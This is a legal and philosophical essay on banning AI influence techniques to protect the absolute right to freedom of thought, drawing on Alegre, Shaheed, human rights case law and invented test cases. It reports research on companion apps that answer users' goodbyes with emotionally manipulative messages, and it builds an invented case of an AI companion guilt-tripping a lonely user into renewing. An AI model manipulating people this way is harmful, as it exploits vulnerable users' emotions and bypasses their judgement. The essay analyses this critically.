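# Banning AI influence techniques to protect freedom of thought, without proof that they work

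## The proposal and the right it appeals to

Freedom of thought is a human right that protects what people think, believe and feel, not what they say or do. It appears in Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and, in binding form, in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on civil liberties. Lawyers long neglected it, perhaps because nobody seemed able to read or control another person's thoughts. Interest has revived with software that infers moods and motives from personal data and tailors messages to them. Some human rights lawyers now argue that states should ban certain AI techniques of this kind outright, without waiting for proof that they change minds or cause harm.

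Existing rules often require more before banning a technique. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative AI only where it distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Anyone who wants a stricter rule has to explain why a technique that may not work, and may not hurt anyone, should be illegal. The lawyers argue first that the right to freedom of thought is unusually strong.

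### What Alegre proposed

Susie Alegre, a barrister and international human rights lawyer, has worked on the argument since 2017. She first applied it to behavioural microtargeting, in which a political campaign builds psychological profiles of individual voters from data such as their Facebook likes and sends each of them messages to match. Press reports had linked the technique to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and many people in politics scoffed at the idea that it had made any difference. In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, Alegre accepted that the technique might not work but considered this secondary. She argued that a campaign that tries to reach and change voters' thoughts without their knowledge is already attempting to interfere with freedom of thought, and that society should not wait "until our thoughts have actually been manipulated" before deciding that the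 technique is wrong.

By 2021 Alegre had turned this into a proposal for regulation. She argued that legislators should be able to prohibit certain practices because of their effect on thinking, whatever field they are used in. In her view, people have the same right whether they are voters, shoppers, patients or suspects, so a technique that is impermissible in an election is also impermissible in a sales campaign. Under the legal test she described, a court asks only whether the facts show an interference with thought. If they do, the practice breaches the right, and a government or company cannot justify it. Alegre named microtargeting, personality profiling and AI that infers emotions from personal data as practices the law should confront. She also accepted that Europe should therefore be willing to close off some lines of research and development altogether.

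Alegre's later statements are more explicit about failed attempts. In *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022), she wrote that efforts to get inside people's minds "do not need to be successful to violate the right". She and Aaron Shull, of the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), repeated the point in CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024).

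The proposal targets influence techniques and leaves most technology alone. An influence technique is a method of changing what people think, feel or do, defined by how it works and not by its message. Alegre argued in a July 2026 keynote that even brain-computer interfaces, devices that link brain activity to a machine, do not inherently violate freedom of thought, but that they need clear limits on the inferences and manipulations their makers may attempt (Open Knowledge Foundation, *The Future of Freedom of Thought*, 2026).

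Alegre wants a technique-based ban, which prohibits a method without requiring proof in each case that it worked or hurt someone. An evidence-based rule applies only where someone shows that distorted behaviour or harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. The closest a UN body has come to asking for a technique-based ban was in 2021, when the Committee on the Rights of the Child encouraged states to "identify, define and prohibit" practices, such as emotional analytics, that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought.

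### Inner forum and outer forum

Human rights lawyers divide freedom of thought into two parts. The *forum internum*, or inner forum, covers a person's thoughts, opinions and beliefs. The *forum externum*, or outer forum, covers the expression of them. If a man believes that his government deserves to fall, no state may punish him for that belief. If he prints a leaflet urging a crowd to storm the ministry, he is acting in the outer forum, where a state may restrict him under certain conditions.

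ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gives the ICCPR's conditions: the law must prescribe the limit, and the limit must be necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. The treaty has no such list for the inner forum. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), an authoritative interpretation of the treaty's Article 18, rules out "any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. Governments may suspend some rights in a national emergency, but not this one. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions just as unconditionally, and lawyers usually treat the two guarantees together.

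Freedom of thought is one of the few absolute rights, which no public interest can justify infringing. Alegre and Shull compare it with the prohibitions on torture and slavery, where a court never considers whether the violator had a good enough reason. Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, which a state may limit if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate to its aim.

A Dutch case shows how a qualified right differs from an absolute one. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to search state data for the people most likely to commit benefit fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for breaching the right to private life. Because that right is qualified, the court had to weigh the state's interest in catching fraud against the intrusion, and a more transparent system might have survived. If the right had been absolute,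 the money saved could not have justified a breach.

Because the right is absolute, a defendant cannot justify an interference and can only deny that one took place, so much depends on what counts as interference. The term means an act that intrudes on what the right protects, whether or not it does further damage. Lawyers disagree about how far the absolute protection reaches, and the case law is thin. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote the first UN report devoted to the right, *Freedom of thought* (2021). He found that the Human Rights Committee had decided the relevant complaints under other rights, with one possible exception. Nobody in the debate thinks that all influence counts as interference. Parents coax children into eating vegetables and advertisers praise their products, and Alegre and Shull state that not every influence on thinking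 violates the right.

### Three protections

Alegre splits the protection of the inner forum into three parts, following the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen's 2006 commentary on the European Convention on Human Rights.

To begin with, people have a right to keep their thoughts private. Alegre's 2017 example was a Cambridge University study, which reported that a profile built from Facebook likes gave more insight into a user's personality than close friends and family had. Someone who likes a post about Salvador Dalí and another about kittens has chosen to disclose those two tastes, but not the temperament that an analyst can compute from a few hundred likes.

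People also have a right not to have their thoughts manipulated. Alegre discussed an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds and found that those who saw more negative material then posted more of it themselves. The company apologised and conceded that it should have run the study differently. Alegre argued that if the experiment interfered with freedom of thought, Facebook should not have run it at all. She applied the same reasoning to governments that use behavioural science to steer citizens towards healthier or thriftier choices, because a good aim does not justify interfering with an absolute right.

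The remaining part is a right not to be penalised for thoughts alone. In 2016 the British car insurer Admiral planned to set young drivers' premiums by assessing their personalities from their Facebook posts. Short sentences and lists would have marked a driver as conscientious, while frequent exclamation marks and words such as "always" might have marked one as overconfident. Facebook refused access to the posts. If the scheme had gone ahead, some drivers would have paid more because of how the insurer thought their minds worked.

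Shaheed wrote that punishing people for their thoughts may violate the right to freedom of thought whether or not the punisher identified those thoughts accurately. In The Breaker's interview *‘Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation’*, Alegre gave the example of software that claims to detect sexual orientation from a photograph, used by a state that criminalises homosexuality. A person whom the software wrongly identifies as gay still goes to prison. Alegre takes a similar view of manipulation, under which a failed attempt to change someone's thoughts may also violate the right.

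Shaheed's own list has a fourth entry, a duty on states to create an environment in which people can think freely. He said it is uncertain what this duty would entail.

### Three things that proof can mean

A critic who demands proof against an AI technique may want evidence of intrusion, efficacy or harm. Intrusion means that the technique accesses a person's thoughts or bypasses her reasoning. Efficacy is whether, and how much, the technique changes thoughts or behaviour in the intended direction. Harm is damage that follows from the change, such as lost money or a worsened illness. People probably confuse the three because they occur together in the worst cases, but they can also occur separately.

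A campaign firm might work out from a woman's browsing that she has been frightened of crime since a burglary, and send her a film of a break-in the night before the election. If she then votes for the party she has always voted for, the firm has still intruded by prying into her fears and playing on them, even though it has not changed her vote.

An influence technique can also work without causing harm. For example, a canteen's ordering app might detect when customers are tired and choosing quickly, and move the lentils to the top of the menu at those moments. Customers might then eat more lentils and be, if anything, healthier for it. That good outcome does not settle whether the app interfered with their thinking. Shaheed wrote that an influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought "even if the desired result is a commonly held ...".

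Harm can also follow from persuasion that doesn't intrude on anyone's thinking. Suppose a man explains to a friend, openly and honestly, why he is putting his savings into a restaurant. The friend thinks it over, invests too, and loses the money when the restaurant closes. The persuasion worked, but the friend relied on their own judgement throughout.

Intrusion, efficacy and harm each take different work to prove. An investigator can establish intrusion by examining how the technique operates, including what data it uses, what instructions its designers wrote, and what the person exposed to it could see. Proving efficacy requires comparing people exposed to the technique with similar people who were not. Proving harm takes longer still, because someone has to follow those people afterwards and trace a loss back to the influence.

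Alegre and Shull write that being manipulated is probably a harm in itself, because it violates an absolute right. By that definition, every interference is harmful. Here, "harm" means only the damage that follows an interference, and Alegre and Shull are describing the interference itself.

### The companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI character who acts as a friend or partner. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that two of the better-known ones, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, and that earlier research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In newer work described in the article, De Freitas and co-authors found that many of the apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed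 longer and wrote more, in some cases with up to 14 times as much engagement after the farewell.

The following invented case goes only a small step further. A user has talked to a companion app most evenings for eight months. He has mentioned eating alone, a friend who stopped answering, and his habit of apologising when he writes too much. The app's software infers from these chats that he is lonely and fears rejection. When his subscription comes up for renewal, the app replaces the standard notice with a message in the companion's voice, telling him that the companion has been worrying he might be about to leave. It sends the message on a Sunday night, when he tends to write most. Other users get different wording at different times, depending on what the software has inferred about them. This is personalized persuasion, meaning influence whose content, wording or timing is fitted to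 data about the individual.

No study shows that the company's tailored appeals increase renewals. The company has never compared them with a plain notice, and the user might well have renewed anyway. The De Freitas findings concern how long people keep chatting after a goodbye, not whether they pay for another year. No one has shown that the appeals do damage either, and the user can afford the modest fee.

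An investigator could still establish from the company's own records that the software made an inference about the user's emotional state, that it used this inference to choose what to say and when, and that nobody told him. Two of Alegre's three protections are directly relevant, the one for private thoughts and the one against manipulation. The third would apply if the company charged lonely users a higher price. These records would be enough for a regulator to enforce a technique-based ban that covered the method, whereas an evidence-based rule would also require the regulator to look for distorted behaviour or likely harm.

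Alegre would probably object to the whole product, not only the renewal message. She told The Breaker that she considers anything that purports to replace human interaction to be manipulation. The case for banning the renewal technique does not depend on such a broad claim.

### The argument in five premises

Alegre has not laid out her case as a numbered argument. Put in that form, it has five premises.

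1. **Freedom of thought is absolute in the inner forum.** This is the position of the Human Rights Committee. Applied to the companion app, it means that the company could not defend an interference by pointing to its revenue, or to the comfort that many users take from the service.

2. **States must protect the right against companies.** The ICCPR binds governments, and the app belongs to a private firm, so the argument needs a link between them. Lawyers supply it with the idea of a positive obligation, a state's duty to protect people from violations by others, including companies. Alegre (2021), in *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, holds that this duty requires adequate legal and regulatory frameworks for business. A government that merely refrained from manipulating its own citizens would have done only part of its job.

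3. **Manipulation interferes with the right.** Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, though scholars dispute the exact definition. What it threatens is mental autonomy, a person's ability to form thoughts and decisions through their own thinking, without illegitimate interference. Shaheed reported growing support among legal scholars for reading freedom of thought as including freedom from manipulation.

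4. **A regulator can identify some AI techniques as manipulative without measuring their effect.** The evidence would come from the way a technique is built and used. Alegre and Shull suggest factors for a future legal test, among them whether the designers meant to bypass rational faculties, whether the practice targets particular vulnerabilities (especially ones known from personal data), whether the people concerned are aware of it, and whether they have a practical ability to say no. In the companion case the relevant facts are the inferred fear of rejection, the wording that plays on it and the silence about both. Renewal figures do not come into it.

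5. **A credible threat of such interference justifies prohibition before anyone has shown efficacy or harm.** Alegre relies here on the precautionary principle, which holds that plausible but uncertain serious harm can justify action before proof. She takes her wording from a definition published in 2005 by UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science. It calls for action against "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", a category that includes harm imposed without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected. The same definition requires scientific grounds for judging a harm plausible, and action in proportion to its seriousness.

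If all five hold, the state has to prohibit the tailored renewal appeals, and the company gains nothing by producing a flat sales chart.

The fifth premise draws on two separate ideas in Alegre's writing. The first is that an attempt to interfere with thought violates the right even if it fails. If so, the violation is certain as soon as the app sends its message, and only the consequences are in doubt. The second is precaution, which matters most to someone who thinks that only a successful intrusion counts as interference. For that person, the message creates a risk of violation, and the case for a ban depends on how plausible and how grave that risk is. The first idea is harder to establish in law, because courts would have to accept that a failed attempt can breach an absolute right, while the second depends more on the facts about the risk.

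## How far the absolute protection of thought reaches

The word "absolute" does not appear in either of the treaty articles that premise 1 mainly rests on. Article 18(1) of the ICCPR gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Article 18(3) allows limits only on the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, so lawyers infer that no limits apply to what people keep in their heads. The Human Rights Committee endorsed that inference in General comment No. 22, which does not bind states as the treaty does. The Committee added that the right covers thought "on all matters" and that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

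Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces, is structured much like Article 18 of the ICCPR. Its second paragraph permits limits only on manifesting religion or beliefs. But the Convention omits Article 9 from its list of rights that governments may never suspend in an emergency, which includes the bans on torture and slavery. The ICCPR's equivalent list includes Article 18.

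The American Convention on Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America, departs further from the model. Its Article 13 protects a single "right to freedom of thought and expression", and Shaheed observed that freedom of thought is apparently not absolute under that article. The ICCPR therefore offers the strongest support for premise 1, and nearly every state in Europe and Latin America has also ratified it.

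### What the drafters left open

Early drafts of the Universal Declaration protected conscience and belief but did not mention thought. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024), in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, traces how it was added. Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, pressed for protection of the inner freedoms. When a later draft dropped freedom of thought, the Soviet delegate objected that science deserved the same protection as religion, and René Cassin of France called the freedom "the basis and the origin of all other rights". Malik and Cassin also distinguished a person's inner convictions from their public expression. Drafters at one stage described the inner freedoms as "absolute and sacred", but the final text omits the phrase, which Yildirim-Vranckaert attributes to matters of language. Other scholars dispute whether the drafting record shows that the delegates meant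 the right to be absolute.

The delegates never defined "thought". Shaheed found that the preparatory papers do not discuss the concept, and reported a view that the drafters left it vague on purpose so that its meaning could develop with science. The drafters were a little clearer about influence. Those who worked on the ICCPR reasoned that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion", though some thought coercion could include improper inducements as well as force.

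The drafters had in mind abuses such as the persecution of dissidents, scientists and free thinkers. During the drafting of the European Convention, Pierre-Henri Teitgen condemned police methods that rob a suspect "of control of his intellectual faculties and of his conscience". A companion app's renewal message is far less serious than a forced confession, but defenders of a ban make the same objection to manipulative software that Teitgen made to those methods, that people lose control over their own thinking.

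Shaheed tried to fill the gap in 2021 with his four possible attributes of the right. Three closely match Alegre's protections, and the fourth is the state's duty to foster free thinking. Instead of manipulation alone, Shaheed wrote of impermissible alteration, which he divided into three kinds. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes brain chemistry or brain function directly, as a drug or an electrical stimulator does. Manipulation takes control of a person's psychological processes by working through them, and the disputed AI techniques would have to count as this kind. He offered factors for recognising manipulation, such as concealment and unequal power, but presented the scheme as a contribution to a debate and asked the UN's human rights bodies to clarify the law.

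### Very few decided cases

Courts have done little to settle these questions. *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003) is the one possible exception Shaheed found in the Human Rights Committee's record. South Korea offered political prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they gave up their views, and Kang refused. The Committee called the system coercive and found a breach.

*Kang* gives Alegre some support, because an attempt to change a man's mind broke the law although it failed. Rollnert-Liern (2026), in *Reconfigurando la libertad de pensamiento ante el impacto de las neurotecnologías*, reports that the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz reads the case as one of psychological manipulation, since the system created and exploited weaknesses in the prisoners. But Kang's refusal brought him harsher conditions and a longer wait for release, whereas the companion app's user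 can ignore the message and lose only the app. The Committee also remarked that South Korea had not shown the system to be necessary for any permitted purpose, although necessity should matter only if the right is qualified rather than absolute.

The European Court of Human Rights has been similarly cautious. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police helped to confine members of an alleged sect in a hotel for "deprogramming". The court decided the case on the right to liberty and did not rule on freedom of thought. It came closer in *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), where doctors at a psychiatric hospital held a woman against her will, gave her antipsychotic drugs and pressed her to take a more critical view of her meditation practice. The court held that a state cannot dictate what a person believes or use coercion to change it. But, as Rollnert-Liern recounts, it found a violation because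 the interference had no basis in law, which is again a test for qualified rights. It also accepted that psychiatrists may try to correct a patient's beliefs if there is a clear and imminent risk that the patient will act on them dangerously.

This mismatch between what judges say and how they decide has led some scholars to doubt the standard view that Article 9 draws a clear line between an absolute inner forum and a qualified outer one. *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum* (Roberts, 2019) challenges that view, and in a later book Roberts concludes that the language of absoluteness is best read as rhetoric stressing the right's importance. There are too few cases to require that conclusion, but nobody can point to a judgment in which a court treated an interference with thought as unlawful and refused to hear any justification.

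### Scope against strength

Courts may avoid the right because taking it literally would cause them trouble. How much trouble depends on what counts as thought, and Shaheed collected several competing definitions. The legal scholar Nita Farahany limits the word to mental products with rich content and excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others include emotions because they make some thoughts more likely than others. Some would add diaries, search histories and the contents of phones, arguing that people think with these as well as with their brains. A person with dementia, for instance, may use a smartphone as a substitute for memory.

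Each addition to what counts as thought brings more of ordinary life under a rule without exceptions. If memories are thoughts, a court may not order a witness to describe what she saw. If search histories are thoughts, detectives may not read a murder suspect's searches even with a warrant. If delusions are thoughts, doctors may not medicate a psychotic patient who is threatening his neighbours. Few people would accept all of these results. Bublitz describes a "tragedy" of absolute rights, which are so strong that judges try to avoid applying them for fear of setting inflexible precedents.

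The companion app raises the same difficulty. Its software inferred a fear of rejection, an emotion, and used it to influence a choice about a subscription, a fairly minor preference. Farahany's definition might exclude both, but a definition broad enough to include them would also cover most of what advertisers try to influence. Defenders of a ban therefore need a way to cover the app without also covering the poster at the bus stop, and scholars have proposed several.

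### Absolute protection for weighty thoughts

One solution is to protect fewer thoughts. The Dutch legal scholar Sjors Ligthart defends what he calls the Moderate view, on which the right primarily covers thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives. Political, philosophical and scientific convictions qualify, but deciding which socks to wear generally does not. In *What is thought, or what should it be?* (2025), Ligthart relies on the drafters' reasons for adding the word "thought" and on the Strasbourg court's repeated statement that Article 9 covers only views of "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

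Bublitz objects that this formula comes from cases about outward conduct. A believer who seeks exemption from military service asks for a privilege that others lack, so judges have good reason to demand a serious conviction. An unexpressed thought affects nobody else, so Bublitz sees no need for that test. Ligthart replies that Article 9 protects the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so when the judges apply the formula to "freedom of thought" they must mean inner thought. Ligthart's argument is the stronger reading of the court's words. But the judges have never used the formula to reject a claim about inner thought, and older decisions took a broader view of what counts as a thought. The former European Commission of Human Rights once treated parents' wish to give their daughter a particular name as a thought.

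On the Moderate view, a ban on manipulative techniques could rest on absolute protection in politics and religion but hardly in shopping. Alegre's claim that a technique forbidden in an election is equally forbidden in a sales campaign would fail. The state could still forbid the app's renewal appeals to protect privacy or mental integrity, but these are qualified rights, so the company could argue that a ban is disproportionate when nobody has shown that the appeals have any effect. The app's user might answer that he is deciding whether to give up what feels to him like a close relationship. The Moderate view leaves unclear whether that decision is weighty enough for absolute protection.

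### Absolute protection from severe interference

Bublitz prefers to define thought broadly and exclude minor interferences. In his account, the qualified rights to privacy and to physical and mental integrity form an outer layer of protection that covers every non-trivial intervention in the mind. Freedom of thought is the inner, absolute layer, and it applies only when an interference is serious enough. He would judge seriousness especially by how intrusive the means are, on a spectrum from brain stimulation without consent to open persuasion. For unclear cases in between, he asks whether the influence respects someone as a thinker in control of her own beliefs, or bypasses that control and exploits her weaknesses.

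Nora Hertz, another legal scholar, also uses a threshold and would count emotions and even unconscious processes as thought. She proposes assessing the intervention's impact on the person's thinking, the intention behind it and its context. Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of thought*, suggest three similar factors for deciding whether protection is absolute or qualified: the mental effects of an interference together with the method used to produce them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context.

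They borrow the approach from the law on torture. The European Convention bans inhuman and degrading treatment absolutely, but the ban applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Judges decide whether it does from the circumstances, including the treatment's effects on the victim and the victim's age and health. Less serious treatment may still infringe the qualified right to private life. Ligthart has since pointed out that a judge who weighs circumstances to decide whether an absolute right applies is doing much of the balancing that the right was supposed to rule out.

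The case for a technique-based ban depends largely on which factors carry the most weight. If the means matter most, as Bublitz suggests, a legislature could describe intrusive methods in advance and forbid them without measuring their effects. Hertz's criterion of intention also supports this approach, because an investigator can look for intention in design documents. The factors of impact and mental effects, however, require evidence of what a technique does. The companion app's user is vulnerable and the setting is intimate, but nobody has measured how the message affects his thinking. A court that gave most weight to effects might leave the case to privacy law. It would also have difficulty with Alegre's view that an attempt is enough, because a wholly unsuccessful attempt has little effect to weigh.

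### Exceptions and presumptions

Other proposals allow exceptions. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), Ligthart argues that established human rights law does not make the right completely absolute and that scholars should not construct it that way. In his view, only the freedom from punishment for one's thoughts has no exceptions. The other protections have implied limits, though none may infringe the right's essence, which he ties to values such as democracy, pluralism, autonomy and dignity. Altering someone's thoughts without consent might be permissible to restore the thinking of a person who is unable to consent, or to prevent serious and imminent harm. When the aim is to protect other people, he would also require the intervention to be demonstrably effective, temporary and reversible, with no less intrusive alternative.

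Under Ligthart's conditions, anyone who interferes with protected thought to avert harm must prove that the interference works, so a lack of evidence counts against them. This reverses the companies' argument that nobody should ban a technique before someone shows that it works. The companion app would fail these conditions because it averts no serious harm. But the conditions support a ban only if the user's thoughts are protected, and Ligthart combines his quasi-absolute approach with the Moderate view, which may well leave them unprotected.

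Rollnert-Liern reaches a similar conclusion without narrowing the definition of thought. He would still call the right absolute, but redefine the word to mean that every intervention in the mind without consent is presumed illegitimate. Anyone who wanted to justify one would have to prove that an interest of comparable importance prevails in the specific case. Because this presumption allows exceptions, he can define thought broadly, including emotions, intuitions and unconscious processes, so the user's fear of rejection would be protected.

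This approach would ban influence techniques but allow exemptions. A regulator would not have to show that a company's tailored renewal appeals change anyone's decision. The company would have to justify the appeals, and neither its revenue nor proof that they fail would count as a comparable interest. A crisis service might well be able to justify inferring from a user's messages that she was suicidal and choosing its words to keep her talking until help arrived. However, Rollnert-Liern wrote about neurotechnology, where an electrode or a drug makes the intervention fairly obvious. Words on a screen are less clearly an intervention, so someone would have to decide which messages trigger the presumption. Otherwise, every advertiser would have to justify every advertisement.

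One objection is that a right with a rebuttable presumption is just a strong qualified right. Rollnert-Liern accepts that "absolute" no longer has its literal meaning, but he argues that the word will still lead judges to read the right broadly and its exceptions narrowly. His position is easier to reconcile with *Mockutė* than a literal reading is. It also weakens premise 1 as originally stated, because a company would at least be allowed to offer a justification.

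### What binds companies

None of these theories applies directly to a private firm, and a user cannot bring a complaint against an app company before the Human Rights Committee or the Strasbourg court. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law, companies should respect human rights. Shaheed relied on these principles when he recommended that technology firms assess whether their products might violate freedom of thought.

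Premise 2 therefore relies on positive obligations. UN treaty bodies recognise them for human rights in general, and the drafting history supports applying them to freedom of thought. Yildirim-Vranckaert found that the delegates who discussed the freedom to hold opinions meant it to protect against interference by private parties as well as governments. Manfred Nowak writes in a leading commentary on the ICCPR that states must not engage in indoctrination, brainwashing or other manipulation, and must prevent private parties from doing so.

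No court appears to have enforced such a duty against manipulative technology, so what it requires must be inferred from cases about other absolute rights. In *A. v. United Kingdom* (1998), a man repeatedly beat his stepson with a garden cane, and an English jury acquitted him after he pleaded reasonable chastisement. The Strasbourg court held the United Kingdom responsible because its law had not adequately protected the boy. In *Siliadin v. France* (2005), a couple in Paris kept a girl from Togo as an unpaid servant. French courts awarded her compensation, but France had no specific offence of servitude and the couple escaped criminal conviction. The Strasbourg court found that France had failed in its duty. A state can therefore breach an absolute right by leaving private conduct legal, and sometimes only a prohibition satisfies the duty. In both cases, however, the victims had suffered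 serious and proven abuse.

International bodies have asked for less than absolute protection against algorithmic influence. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. It warned that fine-grained, subconscious and personalised persuasion may significantly affect people's "cognitive autonomy". The ministers encouraged governments to consider protections beyond existing privacy law, hold public debates about where persuasion becomes unacceptable manipulation, and provide effective legal guarantees through appropriate and proportionate measures. They asked governments to act without waiting for proof of harm, but they did not ask for a ban, and a declaration of this kind is not legally binding.

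The Committee on the Rights of the Child went further in paragraph 62 of its General comment No. 25 (2021). It wanted states to put their prohibitions on manipulating children's thoughts into data protection rules and design standards, which apply before a product reaches a child. It also said states should ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". The paragraph does not require that the influence succeed or do damage. Read literally, it covers a reading app that cheers when a child finishes a chapter, so a legislature would have to narrow it. It also concerns only children, whose developing brains, Shaheed noted, make them more susceptible to having their thoughts altered by coercion. A government could follow the recommendation and still leave the adult user of the companion app unprotected.

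### How absolute the duty to prevent is

A government can always comply with a duty not to manipulate its citizens by refraining, but a duty to stop everyone else from manipulating them has no natural limit. In principle, it could lead the state to inspect every app, sales script and sermon. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this general problem in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection from a violent stalker. It held that a duty to protect must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Courts usually ask whether a state took reasonable steps, and they leave it some choice about which ones to take.

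So the right can be absolute even though the state's duty to prevent private violations of it is not. The state may consider the cost and side effects of different ways of protecting users' freedom of thought, but it may not decide that the app company's profits outweigh that freedom. Instead of a ban, it might require companies to disclose emotional profiling, get separate consent for it, or submit their designs to an audit. Yildirim-Vranckaert suggests that states may have very little or almost no discretion where freedom of thought is concerned, but no court has settled this.

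Defenders of a ban can reply that the worse the violation, the less choice the state has in how to address it. Nobody would accept a law that allowed servitude as long as employers disclosed it. If the renewal appeals violate an absolute right, labelling them is not enough either. The comparison is imperfect, because a person cannot make servitude lawful by agreeing to it but can agree to influences on her mind, as she does when she visits a hypnotherapist. A rule requiring consent might therefore remove the interference altogether, but only if the consent were genuine. Rollnert-Liern describes a Spanish experiment in which violent offenders agreed to electrical brain stimulation to reduce aggression. The justice ministry suspended it in 2019 after the national ombudsman questioned whether prisoners could consent freely. A lonely man is also in a weak position when the request for consent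 comes from the companion he is afraid of losing.

A broad duty to protect thought also gives governments power over what people hear. Loukis Loucaides, a former Strasbourg judge, suggested that states could fulfil it with laws against "indoctrination, propaganda, dissemination of false information to the public". Such laws would conflict with freedom of expression, and a government could also use them against its critics. Shaheed recorded similar warnings that states might cite the duty to justify controlling information. He also recorded experts' advice against hastily banning every form of thought alteration. A rule limited to particular techniques is harder for officials to abuse than one about propaganda, provided its drafters can define those techniques without reference to the content of the message.

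Under current law, then, premises 1 and 2 support a duty on states to protect people effectively from companies that interfere with their thoughts. They allow a state to meet this duty with a ban, but they require one only where the interference is so grave that nothing weaker would protect the people exposed to it.

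## Telling manipulation from persuasion

Premise 3 of the argument is that manipulation interferes with freedom of thought, and premise 4 is that a regulator can recognise some AI techniques as manipulative without measuring their effect. Both premises need a workable definition of manipulation. Alegre wrote in 2017 that any technology designed to manipulate how people think or feel would be impermissible, but she left others to draw the line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion. Philosophers and lawyers have since drawn it in at least half a dozen ways.

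It helps to try each proposal on the same cases. The companion app's tailored renewal message is one, and these four are also invented:

- A city's chatbot argues for a new tram line. It tells a father about safer streets near the school and a shopkeeper about passing trade. Both arguments are true and relevant, but neither man knows that the software chose his from a profile of him.
- A woman believes that NASA staged the moon landings. A chatbot tells her that it has a different view, asks for her reasons and answers each one with evidence she can check. She changes her mind.
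- An animal shelter's television advertisement shows a shivering dog to sad music. The shelter's name and a request for money stay on the screen throughout.
- A smoker installs an app to help him quit and picks the setting that asks it to push hard. When his phone's data suggest a craving, the app sends him a photograph of his daughter and asks whether he is going to let her down.

Most people would probably accept the moon-landing chatbot and the shelter's advertisement but object to the companion app. The tram arguments and the stop-smoking app are harder to judge. A definition that classed the chatbot as manipulation and the companion app as persuasion would be badly wrong.

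### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Shaheed divided the impermissible alteration of thought into coercion, direct modification of the brain, and manipulation. The Human Rights Committee has treated both threats of violence or punishment and restrictions on access to education, medical care or jobs as coercive. Modifying a person's brain may violate freedom of thought unless the person has given free and informed consent. None of the five cases involves a threat of force or a device that acts on the brain, so if any violates freedom of thought, it does so through manipulation.

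Shaheed suggested four factors for judging such cases. The first is consent, which may be tacit but has to be free and informed. The second is concealment, or whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence, for example because a label identifies an advertisement. The third is unequal power, in particular whether the stronger party uses its position to promote one narrative and shut out others. The fourth is harm, on which Shaheed reported a disagreement. Some commentators use harm, whether intended or actual, to separate manipulation from permissible influence. Others say that proof of harm is not always necessary, and that harm only makes a violation worse.

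Shaheed did not settle this disagreement, and premise 4 depends on how it is resolved. If manipulation requires actual harm, a regulator cannot identify it from the way a product works. If it requires only an intention to harm, design documents might reveal that intention, but the companion app's makers presumably want the user's money and do not intend to harm him. Premise 4 holds only if harm is an aggravating factor rather than a requirement.

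The companion app does badly on the other three factors. The user never agreed to the emotional profiling or was told about it, and the company knows far more about his fears than he knows about its methods. The smoker, by contrast, asked for what he got. The tram chatbot conceals its tailoring and has more information than its listeners, but its statements are true, so applying the factors gives no clear answer. Shaheed said their relative importance may vary from case to case. Unequal power might matter most when software filters what children see, while a court might require harm before interfering between parent and child. That flexibility is more useful to a judge who has heard all the facts than to a legislature trying to tell companies in advance what they may not build.

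### Bypassing or subverting reason

Few kinds of influence would count as manipulation if we took literally the common idea that persuasion appeals to reason and manipulation bypasses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that the clearest examples would be hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as popular accounts suggest. Guilt trips and nagging would not qualify, because their victims can still deliberate. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a candidate who drops biblical references into his speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. This works only because the voters reason from what they hear.

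A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers far too much. Photographs of smokers' diseased lungs would qualify even when they tell the viewer nothing new. Wearing a clean shirt to a job interview would also qualify, since it is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days.

In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, the manipulator uses a person's ability to reason to make her respond worse to the reasons she has. The companion app's message fits this well. The user has reasons to renew or cancel, such as the price and whether the evening chats do him good, but the message makes him feel guilty about the worries of a character whose lines a program writes. The moon-landing chatbot does the opposite, because it gives the woman better reasons than she had. The tram chatbot passes too, unless it leaves out something important, such as the tax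 rise that will pay for the line. The shelter's advertisement is acceptable if the pity it arouses fits the facts, but not if the shelter has no animals and plenty of money.

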